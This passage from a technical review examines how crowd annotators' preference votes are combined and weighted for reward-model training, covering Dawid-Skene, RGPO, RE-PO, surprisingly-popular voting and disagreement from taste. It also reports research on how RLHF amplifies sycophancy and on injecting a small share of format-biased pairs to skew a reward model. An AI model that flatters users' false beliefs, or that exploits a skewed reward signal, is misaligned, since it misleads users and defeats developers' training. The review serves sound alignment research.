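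The team then trained simulated robots on labels from two crowds of 15 annotators. They chose the first crowd because the spectral method had an accuracy advantage of about four points there, and robots trained on the spectral method's labels did better on all three tasks. In the second crowd, where the two methods were about equally accurate, the benefit was minimal. The spectral method needs every annotator to judge every pair, and large preference datasets fall far short of that.

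Another simulated crowd had 11 annotators who wanted a robot to run forward and four who wanted it to jump. Early in training, a cutoff near zero separated the two groups' weights. The method can therefore reveal a minority with different goals, but using the weights unchanged would reverse some of its members' votes.

### How much weighting helps on real labels

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan et al., 2026) compared these methods on six crowdsourced datasets with known answers. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which are close to accuracy here.

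| Dataset | Average annotator accuracy | Votes per item | Majority | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals (15 kinds) | 66% | 5 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| Music genres (10) | 73% | 4 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| Film reviews (2 answers) | 77% | 5.6 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Sentence pairs (2 answers) | 84% | 10 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10H photographs (10 kinds) | 95% | 51 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
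| CIFAR-10N photographs (10 kinds) | 82% | 3 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 |

Weighting improved results by up to ten points on music and by two or three on film reviews, but made little difference on the photographs. Dawid-Skene was slightly worse than majority voting on CIFAR-10N, perhaps because it had to estimate 90 numbers per annotator from about 200 votes each. For classifiers trained on the labels, no method was significantly better than majority voting in both F1 and calibration.

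Annotators in all of these datasets are well above chance on average. Even 66% is far above the 7% that guessing would give with 15 kinds of animal. The results are good evidence for weighting when annotators are competent but unequal, but they provide little evidence about pairs on which most people are 55% accurate.

### Reliability weighting in preference training

Two recent methods apply these ideas to preference data. Both adjust how the language model itself is trained, through DPO and related losses, so neither directly tests a reward model.

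#### RGPO

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) introduced RGPO, which applies Dawid-Skene to the helpfulness votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Each vote is for one of the two responses or for a tie. RGPO drops every pair whose most probable label is a tie and trains on the rest.

It also gives contested pairs less influence. Each annotator's reliability is the average probability of a correct vote across the three possible answers. RGPO computes the reliability-weighted share of votes for each response, leaving out ties, and measures the disagreement H, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. It then multiplies the pair's loss by

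½ × (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

where λ is a setting that controls how steeply the multiplier rises with agreement. With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a multiplier of 0.88 and a 3–1 pair gets 0.59. An evenly split pair still gets 0.50, so the adjustment is fairly mild.

When Huang and colleagues used Dawid-Skene instead of weighting annotators equally, the share of pairs labelled as ties rose from 12.3% to 29.0% in MultiPref and from 11.7% to 31.9% in HelpSteer2. RGPO therefore trained on about 7,400 MultiPref pairs instead of about 9,200. Huang and colleagues interpret the extra ties as ambiguous pairs that equal weighting had forced into a decision. This is plausible, but neither dataset has correct answers to check it against.

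The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref. In both benchmarks, an AI judge compares the model's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score corrects for the judge's preference for long responses.

| Training method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal weights | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident pairs | 36.1% | 45.2% |
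| RGPO without reliability estimation | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without the loss multiplier | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the new labels and the dropped pairs. The loss multiplier helped only when combined with them; on its own, it left the Arena-Hard score below that of plain DPO. Removing the pairs annotators said they were least confident about was enough alone to produce half of the Arena-Hard gain. A useful control would drop as many pairs as RGPO does but choose them by vote split alone.

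RGPO improved 32 of 36 results across two datasets, two language models, three training losses and three scores. All four declines were for Qwen2.5-7B, including a fall on Arena-Hard from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, plain DPO made Llama-3-8B worse, and RGPO raised it above its starting point on only one of the three scores.

HelpSteer2 also has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list instead, treating the first rating of every pair as if it came from the same person. They found systematic differences between positions, but the ratings in one position may still come from many people. RGPO helped anyway, which suggests that some of its benefit comes from filtering contested pairs rather than from knowing which annotators are reliable.

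#### RE-PO

Dawid-Skene needs several votes on the same item. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, avoid this requirement by using the language model in training as a second opinion. Their formula has the same form as Crowd-BT, with the model's own preference probability in place of separate scores. If the model gives the chosen response a probability m of being better, and the annotator's reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

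w = m × η / (m × η + (1 − m) × (1 − η))

RE-PO uses w as a soft label and keeps updating each annotator's η towards the average w of their labels. For an annotator with η = 0.9, w is 0.9 if the model gives the label a probability of m = 0.5. If m is 0.05, w falls to 0.32.

When η is above 0.5, w is always above m, so a label with a low w still pulls the model towards the annotator's choice. It does not reverse the direction of training, as Cao and colleagues write that it does, but the pull is much weaker. In the example it is 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27, compared with 0.95 in ordinary DPO.

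When RE-PO estimated a separate reliability for each annotator in MultiPref, it raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains remained with a different AI judge.

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues used preference data without annotator identities and treated all labels as coming from one annotator. RE-PO beat the standard version of each of the four training losses on both models, but ordinary label smoothing sometimes beat RE-PO. With the CPO loss on Mistral-7B, for example, smoothing scored 28.5% and RE-PO 27.6%. The starting value of η also affected the results. Mistral-7B trained with DPO scored 35.5% when η started at 0.9, but about 31% when it started at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55.

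Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers each annotator's true reliability if the language model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. They note that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. If the model and the annotators share a bias, such as a preference for polished responses, the model will also assign high confidence to the annotators' mistakes, and RE-PO will underestimate the reliability of anyone who disagrees.

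The scores for both methods come from AI judges, so they show that these judges preferred the resulting models' responses, not that the training labels became more accurate. A judge biased towards polished responses could even give a method a higher score for keeping labels that favour polish.

### Why the estimates fail near chance

Even with known answers, small differences in accuracy are hard to detect. After n items, the 95% margin of error for an annotator with accuracy near 0.5 is about 0.98/√n. Reducing it to two percentage points, the difference between 0.52 and 0.50, takes about 2,400 items. Even then, an annotator whose true accuracy is 0.52 will score significantly above 0.50 only about half the time.

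Annotators in MultiPref gave about 184 judgements each on average, which leaves a margin of error of seven points in an annotator's estimated reliability. In HelpSteer3-Preference the average is at most about 32, and the margin is 17 points. The uncertainty is greater without known answers, because the labels used to score the annotators are also uncertain. Huang and colleagues found that the MultiPref annotators with the lowest estimated reliability were mostly people who had labelled very few pairs.

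Precise estimates would not help much here. If three annotators have accuracies of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, their majority vote is right 57.5% of the time. The ideal weights always follow the most accurate annotator, which raises this to 60%.

#### Swapped labels

Like a plain agreement rate, Dawid-Skene cannot show whether annotators are usually right or usually wrong. Suppose every final label in the small table were reversed. Ana and Ben would then be wrong on all six pairs, and the other three would still be right on half. The observed votes have exactly the same probability under this explanation as under the original. The algorithm reaches the original only because it starts from the vote shares, which amounts to assuming that most annotators are right more often than chance.

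Wullschleger and colleagues consider this a small risk, since a swap would probably require more than half of the labels to be wrong. That is reassuring for a dataset as a whole, but more than half of the labels could still be wrong within a group of hard items.

#### When most annotators share a mistake

Suppose five annotators judge the same 100 pairs of responses. On 70 pairs, all five choose the better response. On the other 30, the worse response is more polished and four annotators choose it, while the fifth checks the facts and chooses the better one. The fifth annotator is right on 100% of the pairs and the others on 70%.

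Starting from the vote shares, Dawid-Skene estimates an accuracy of 94% for the four annotators and 76% for the fifth. After one round, it assigns the wrong answer a probability above 99.9% on all 30 pairs. Its final estimates are 100% for the four and 70% for the fifth, but the true accuracies are the reverse. A developer who rehired annotators based on these estimates would drop the only one who checked the facts.

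Dropping annotators who disagree with the rest seems likely to reinforce any error the others share. Hovy and colleagues point out that removing the person with the lowest agreement always raises overall agreement, however good that person's work is. If the goal is higher agreement, there is no clear point to stop removing people until only one is left.

GLAD models item difficulty but does not solve this problem. As an item gets harder, β approaches zero and the accuracy of an annotator with positive ability falls toward 0.5, but never below it. GLAD therefore cannot represent an item that misleads competent annotators. If four out of five annotators choose the polished response, the model fits the votes best by treating that response as correct.

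Older models from educational testing, which Wullschleger and colleagues also tried, do allow accuracy below one half. In the simplest of them, the probability of a correct vote is σ(ability − difficulty), so most people get a sufficiently hard question wrong. This model can favor a minority's label if those annotators did best on other items. On the six datasets, however, it scored within a point of GLAD. It also requires dissenters to have shown greater ability elsewhere, and the fifth annotator had no chance to do so because they only matched the rest on the 70 easy pairs.

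### Test items with known answers

Information from outside the votes can avoid this circularity. The most direct method is to mix in items whose answers the developer already knows, which shows how often each annotator is right without assuming that the majority is right. These items can also improve the models above. Whitehill and colleagues describe fixing the known labels in GLAD to improve its estimates of the other quantities. MACE users can supply a file of such items, which the Information Sciences Institute says improves accuracy.

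A short test is enough to tell an expert from a guesser. Someone with an accuracy of 0.9 will get at least 15 of 20 items right 99% of the time, while a guesser will do so only 2% of the time. A 20-item test could therefore have identified the experienced readers who recognised AI-written articles almost perfectly, but it is too short to rank annotators whose accuracies lie between 0.50 and 0.60.

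The test items must resemble the hard items in the dataset. If the developer in the example above tested the five annotators only on ordinary pairs, all of them would score 100%. Even a test with the right mix of pairs would be inadequate if it produced only one accuracy per person. Four annotators at 0.70 have a combined weight of 3.4, while a fifth at 0.95 has 2.9, so the four would still outvote the fifth. The weights are ideal only when annotators' errors are independent, and these four make the same errors.

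The developer would have to score the two kinds of pairs separately. The test would then show that the four annotators are always wrong when the more polished response is worse, and their votes on those pairs would be reversed. This requires the developer to suspect already that polish misleads people, to be able to recognise the affected pairs, and to have correct answers for enough of them.

### The surprisingly popular answer

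*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that needs no known answers and no record of past performance. Each person gives the answer they think is right and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes, and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. "No" therefore receives more votes than the group as a whole predicted.

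The same could happen with a preference pair. Suppose response A is polished but contains an invented citation, and response B is plainer and correct. Six of ten annotators choose A and predict on average that 85% of people will choose A too. The four who choose B notice the invented citation but expect 70% of people to miss it.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of votes | 60% | 40% |
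| Average predicted share | 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79% | 21% |
| Difference | −19 points | +19 points |

The method selects B, although A won the vote. If the average prediction for A had been 50%, A would have been the surprisingly popular answer and the method would have selected it.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. Later tests have been encouraging but less striking. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) applied it to predictions of football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. It slightly outperformed other methods when they used judgements from people with demonstrated expertise. Hosseini and colleagues (2021) extended it to rankings, which are closer to preference data, and found that even a little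 information about people's predictions helped it outperform standard voting rules.

The method depends on some annotators noticing what the others miss. It could not have corrected the labels on the 633 generated video clips that all five reviewers called real, because a unanimous answer can't be less popular than predicted. The annotators who notice a flaw must also expect others to miss it. If the four annotators had assumed that the invented citation was obvious to everyone, they would have predicted few votes for A, and A might have won.

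Small panels are another obstacle. With ten voters, the share choosing A varies by about 15 points by chance, so a gap of 19 points is weak evidence. Reducing that variation to half the gap would take about 27 votes per pair, and each voter would also have to answer a second question. Public preference datasets have five or fewer votes per pair, so a single vote changes the share by at least 20 points, enough to reverse the result in this example.

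## Disagreement that is not error

Majority voting, reliability weighting and the surprisingly popular method are all designed to recover a correct answer from the votes. When annotators split over a matter of taste, there may be no correct answer, in which case outvoting the minority does not correct an error.

### Why annotators split

Zhang and colleagues examined the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as contested if annotators chose different responses, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. This covered 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The table gives the causes they found in samples of these pairs. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

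| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
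| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and neither length is a mistake. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server's virtues, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

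Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste instead of annotator error, but the table supports a weaker claim. Almost any two responses differ in length, so annotators who clicked at random would also produce contested pairs that differ in length. The same count for uncontested pairs would show whether length divides people. The researchers also inferred the causes themselves, with only moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58), and they could have missed the same subtle errors that the annotators missed. Still, missed errors would have to be common to explain most of these splits.

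### Reward models that predict a spread

Ideally, a reward model would give contested pairs smaller margins than unanimous ones. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models give both similar margins. One of their models, trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. When most annotators saw a tie, the difference was 0.86.

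The team also measured how well a small margin identifies contested pairs, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on every vote, which is equivalent to using soft labels. Training on every vote made the model less confident even on pairs where annotators agreed. Its average confidence in the winner of those pairs fell from 79% to 67%. The model had not learned to predict from the text which responses would divide people.

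Even a perfectly trained single-score model would lose some information. A margin of zero can mean that nobody cares which response they get, or that half the annotators strongly prefer each one. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The difference between two rewards then follows a normal distribution with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

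variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

During training, the correlation ρ rises with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference from −0.5 to 0.5 counts as a tie, a larger one of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything beyond that as a strong preference. If the two means are equal and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will declare a tie. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split evenly between the two responses.

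This model scored 0.615 at detecting contested pairs in MultiPref and 0.582 in HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual votes about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. A model that predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 ratings scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better than chance, but a developer who used these models to discard contested pairs would also discard many uncontested ones.

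Fang and colleagues identified a problem with learning a spread from plain A-or-B choices. If r is a response's mean reward and s its standard deviation, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, so the choices alone cannot determine the size of the spread. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs for ties and strong preferences set a scale. Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels per response, which record whether it meets a low standard of quality and whether it meets a high one. Suppose the standards sit at −1 and +1. If 84% of judgements put a response above the low standard and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

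With these labels, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the version without them and 71.7% for an ordinary model trained on soft labels. But on PPE-P, one of the new versions scored 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%. The extra labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek judges, so some of the RewardBench gain may come from copying a stronger model. Each response also received only one machine verdict per standard. The learned spread may therefore partly measure how hard those verdicts are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

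### Psychiatrists with different standards

Experts can disagree for principled reasons too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. After a 90-minute group practice session, they used 5-point scales to rate eight qualities, including empathy, potential harm and clarity about the AI's limits. Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

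Disagreement was high for responses that risked supporting suicide (an average deviation of 0.598 points from the mean rating) or self-harm (0.566). Jafari and colleagues write in their abstract that these responses produced more disagreement than any other category, but the average deviation was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. It was lowest for ADHD, at 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but is only 0.14 points on a 5-point scale.

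Much of the disagreement came from some psychiatrists being stricter than others. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for clarity about the AI's limits, while another averaged 3.8. This matters a lot if a developer averages the ratings, because a 4 and a 2 become a 3, which neither psychiatrist gave. It matters less for pairwise comparisons, because a rater who marks everything two points lower can still prefer the same responses.

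In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third emphasised cultural context. Jafari and colleagues take this as evidence that the disagreement is principled. The consistent gaps between raters support this interpretation, but the interviews alone would not, since choice-blindness experiments show that people will explain choices they never made. Three people are also too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists.

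### Votes with no preference behind them

A split vote can also come from people who have no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check for this before they decide how to combine votes. They sort responses into four categories:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
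- A **constructed preference** is one that a person forms on the spot, from whatever stands out. An annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from a faulty task or a careless reading. One annotator gave 47 points to a response that merely repeated the prompt, and 1 point on another occasion.
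- A **genuine preference** reflects the person's values or tastes, and should be fairly stable.

The consistency tests check whether an annotator gives the same answer when an item is repeated later, when its wording changes or when the two responses swap places, and whether answers to related items are consistent with each other. None of these tests detects annotators who interpret the question differently from one another but are each consistent, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting.

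Ghafouri and colleagues applied the repetition test to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts do not measure how common non-attitudes are, because the team selected only inconsistent cases. The team also based its classifications partly on what the exchange was about, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

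The wording test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark in which Americans rated how harmful various prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Two prompts about sabotaging a nuclear reactor received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. Adding annotators would not remove that 15-point gap, because the wording seems to have shifted many people's ratings in the same direction.

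Non-attitudes affect soft labels and majority labels differently. Suppose 30% of annotators have no real preference and choose at random, while 80% of the rest choose A. A's expected share of the vote falls from 80% to 71%, and adding more annotators doesn't remove that error from a soft label. The majority still favours A, though small panels will pick B more often than they would without the random votes.

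### Does removing inconsistent annotators reveal bias?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent PluriHarms annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and raised mean ratings by about 13 points. They conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness, but their analysis supports a narrower conclusion.

The team grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied across different prompts in a theme. They divided this by the variance of random sets of the same person's ratings. This part of the study did not use repeated or reworded prompts. Someone who rates mild self-harm prompts 20 and severe ones 90 therefore looks inconsistent, even if they would give exactly the same ratings again, while someone who rates them all between 95 and 100 looks consistent. The scale stops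 at 100, so people who rate nearly everything in a theme as very harmful have little room to vary. The strong correlation between inconsistency and lower harm ratings (−0.65) may therefore be partly a product of the measure.

The 13-point figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves rated about equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only half as much, or about 6.6 points. The gap is too large to come from splitting the annotators at random, which would typically produce a gap of about three points, based on the reported test statistic.

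To count flipped labels, the team repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, the label changed for 17 prompts when panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Assuming the benchmark has 150 prompts, 17 is 11%. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

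A fair test would compare these counts with the effect of removing the same number of people at random. If the share of annotators who consider a prompt harmful is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts, removing a random 50 of 100 annotators would flip the full group's majority on roughly 4% of prompts, or six out of 150, while two single panels of five from the same group would disagree on about 22%. Ghafouri and colleagues drew many panels per prompt, so the 4% is probably the better comparison, and both of their counts exceed it.

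The filter therefore seems to separate stricter annotators from more permissive ones. That does not make the permissive ones wrong, because nobody has a correct harm rating to compare them with. *PluriHarms* interprets disagreement in the same data as a real difference in perspective, and reports that models adapted to individual annotators predicted ratings better than models built on a consensus. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether their filter would improve a reward model.

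Repeating some items would test consistency more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that the cheapest version adds 5% to the cost. At that rate, an average MultiPref annotator would see at most 15 repeats.

### A mild majority against a strong minority

Suppose all the votes are genuine. Response A opens with a joke and response B does not. Of the people asked, 60% mildly prefer A, and 40% strongly prefer B because the joke offends them. On HelpSteer's comparison scale, a mild preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 3.

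| Method | Result | Response favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A wins 60–40 | A |
| Soft label | 0.6 for A, a margin of 0.41 | A |
| Average strength | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | B |
| Every vote, with the loss weighted by strength | 0.33 for A, a margin of −0.69 | B |

The last two methods are fairer to the people who are offended, but they reward exaggeration if the minority merely uses stronger words. A model that predicts a normal distribution cannot represent this group, because B has the higher mean but A has more votes, and in a normal distribution the response with the higher mean also wins most of the votes.

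When annotators compare more than two responses, a Bradley-Terry model can reflect strength of preference even if nobody states it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. So 60% prefer blue to red by one place, and 40% prefer red to blue by two places.

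Across all the pairwise comparisons, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2. If every pair receives the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks the options by these totals, which voting theorists call Borda counts. Red therefore comes first, and the best-fitting scores give it a 58% chance of beating blue, although blue won that comparison 3–2.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that developers should avoid this by taking the majority label for each pair before fitting the model. Blue then beats both other colours and comes first. They prove that if every annotator ranks all the responses and one response beats every other by majority vote, this procedure always gives that response the top score. Fitting Bradley-Terry to all the votes does not guarantee this.

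The colours also show why someone might want that guarantee. Without green, blue would win, but adding green, which nobody ranks first, changes the winner to red. In reward model training, the options are whatever responses the developer happened to sample, and the choice of samples seems a poor reason for one response to outrank another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a similar weakness of Borda counts, in which adding near-copies of an option can change the result.

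The argument is limited, however. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so both procedures favour the same one. Different majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no ranking satisfies all of them. Xiao and colleagues prove that ordinary Bradley-Terry training respects majorities when each pair has a single annotator, and suggest that this helps explain RLHF's success. But the majority in that case is one annotator's vote, which may differ from what most people would choose.

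In the same paper, Xiao and colleagues argue for keeping the distribution of labels. If three people prefer one response and two prefer another, a language model that always gives the first response ignores the preference of the other two. They suggest that the model give the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%. This requires knowing how the labels were split, which a soft label preserves and a majority label discards.

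Matching the vote shares does not necessarily satisfy more people. In the joke example, always giving A leaves 40% of users with the response they like less, and all of them strongly object to it. Giving A 60% of the time leaves 48% with the response they like less, but only half of them, or 24% of all users, strongly object. Always giving B disappoints 60%, all of them mildly.

A language model that knew which response each user wanted would avoid the trade-off, so the distribution is most useful when the model can adapt to the user or ask a question. Current evaluation methods may discourage asking. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to unclear prompts, those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, while those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48.

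### What an annotator's judgement is for

The right choice between these rules depends on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under the extension model, they stand in for the developer and apply its judgement to cases it has no time to decide. Under the evidence model, they provide information, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, they have a right to decide because they represent the public.

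| Role of the judgement | Example question | Rule that Coyne supports |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response best fits company policy? | Usually a single yes-or-no label |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this statement true? | Usually a single yes-or-no label |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people find this offensive? | The share of votes |
| Authority | Should the system be able to say this? | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

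The roles also determine which of the earlier methods make sense. Dawid-Skene's weighting can help when the question has a correct answer, but in a survey of community opinion it would give less weight to the minority views that the survey is supposed to count. High agreement between annotators is a reasonable goal under the extension model but a misleading one for a survey. Under the authority model, a developer may need to give a minority group extra weight.

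For factual questions, a yes-or-no label can still be too confident when annotators' accuracy is near chance. The probability that the answer is correct would be a better target than either that label or the vote share.

Coyne finds all three roles in published work, often mixed together. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and favoured annotators who agreed with its researchers, which fits the extension model. Anthropic's early project let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as an example of the evidence model. The authority model requires a random or representative sample of the public and a developer willing to be bound by the result, neither of which ordinary crowdwork provides.

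Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role in each. For a response to someone in crisis, a developer could ask clinicians whether the medical information is accurate and combine their answers into one label. It could keep the full range of their views on how directive the response should be. Whether the AI should discuss the subject at all is a policy question, which the developer could decide itself or put to a representative panel.

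## How label errors pass into the reward model

When one response is better than the other, a wrong label teaches the reward model to prefer the worse one. Scattered errors mostly weaken what the model learns, but errors that favour one trait, such as a confident tone or a polished layout, teach it to reward that trait.

### Random and feature-linked errors

Suppose a share q of annotators would choose response A, and careless clicks reverse each label with probability e, whatever the responses contain. The share of labels for A then becomes

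0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (q − 0.5)

At e = 0.2, a 90% preference shrinks to 74% and a 60% preference to 56%. The implied reward margins fall from 2.20 to 1.05 and from 0.41 to 0.24. Random flips never reverse a preference as long as e is below 0.5, but they make it harder to measure. Matching the precision of clean labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is about 3 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4.

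Feature-linked errors have a different effect, as the earlier dataset of easy and hard pairs shows. Annotators label the easy 70% of pairs with 75% accuracy and the hard 30% with 40% accuracy. Suppose the two responses in an easy pair are equally polished, while the worse response in a hard pair is more polished. A reward model that gives one bonus for quality and another for polish can fit both groups. The easy pairs imply a quality bonus of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. In the hard pairs, the quality bonus minus the polish bonus must equal ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41, so the polish bonus is 1.50. The table compares this dataset with one that has the same error rate but spreads the errors at random.

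| | Random, 1 vote | Random, majority of 5 | Polish-linked, 1 vote | Polish-linked, majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 35.5% | 24.3% | 35.5% | 27.7% |
| Bonus for quality | 0.60 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.16 |
| Bonus for polish | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.92 |
| Predicted preference for the more polished of two equally good responses | 50% | 50% | 82% | 95% |

Collecting more pairs brings the estimated polish bonus closer to zero in the random dataset and closer to 1.50 in the polish-linked one. The additional data therefore makes the second model's estimate more precise without correcting its error.

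As shown earlier, a majority vote of five concentrates the errors on the hard pairs, so polish now accounts for three-quarters of the mistakes. Voting has also nearly doubled the polish bonus, but the quality bonus has grown by about the same factor, so the model ranks responses much as before. The larger bonuses matter when a developer uses the scores to train a language model.

### How training amplifies a rewarded trait

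The ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift is known: it multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(β × reward), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a language model writes polished responses 10% of the time, and they are no better than its plain ones. With β = 1 and a polish bonus of 1.50, the odds of a polished response rise 4.5-fold, and its share rises to 33%. With the five-vote bonus of 2.92, the share rises to 67%. A stronger drift penalty would undo the difference, but it would also limit what the language model learns about quality.

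Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for this change. They apply it to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. If a share p of the original model's responses has some trait, training changes that share by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among responses with the trait, m₀ is the average among the rest, and Z is the average over all responses. In the polish example, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (4.5 − 1)/1.35, or 23 percentage points. If the original model never produces the trait, p is zero and the trait cannot be amplified.

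A reward model can favour honest corrections on average and still make sycophancy more common. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of sycophantic responses score 0 and 10% score 4. Sycophantic responses then average only 0.4. But at β = 1, m₁ (for sycophantic responses) is 6.4 and m₀ (for corrections) is 2.7, so training increases sycophancy, because a few very persuasive responses outweigh the rest. At β = 0.1, sycophancy would decrease slightly. A developer who tests the reward model only on typical responses could miss this effect.

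Very few labels are enough to create such a bonus. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every training pair that contained a given format, then added pairs whose responses were identical except that the chosen one had the format. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%, and its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Randomly flipping 0.7% of the labels would shrink each preference by about 1.4%. The experiment is an extreme case, since the added pairs isolated the format perfectly and no other pairs contradicted them. Ordinary labelling errors occur in pairs that also differ in other ways, so they would have a weaker effect.

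Llama-3-8B already used bold text and lists often, and DPO training on preferences from these reward models made it use them more, even with the reward model trained without the added pairs.

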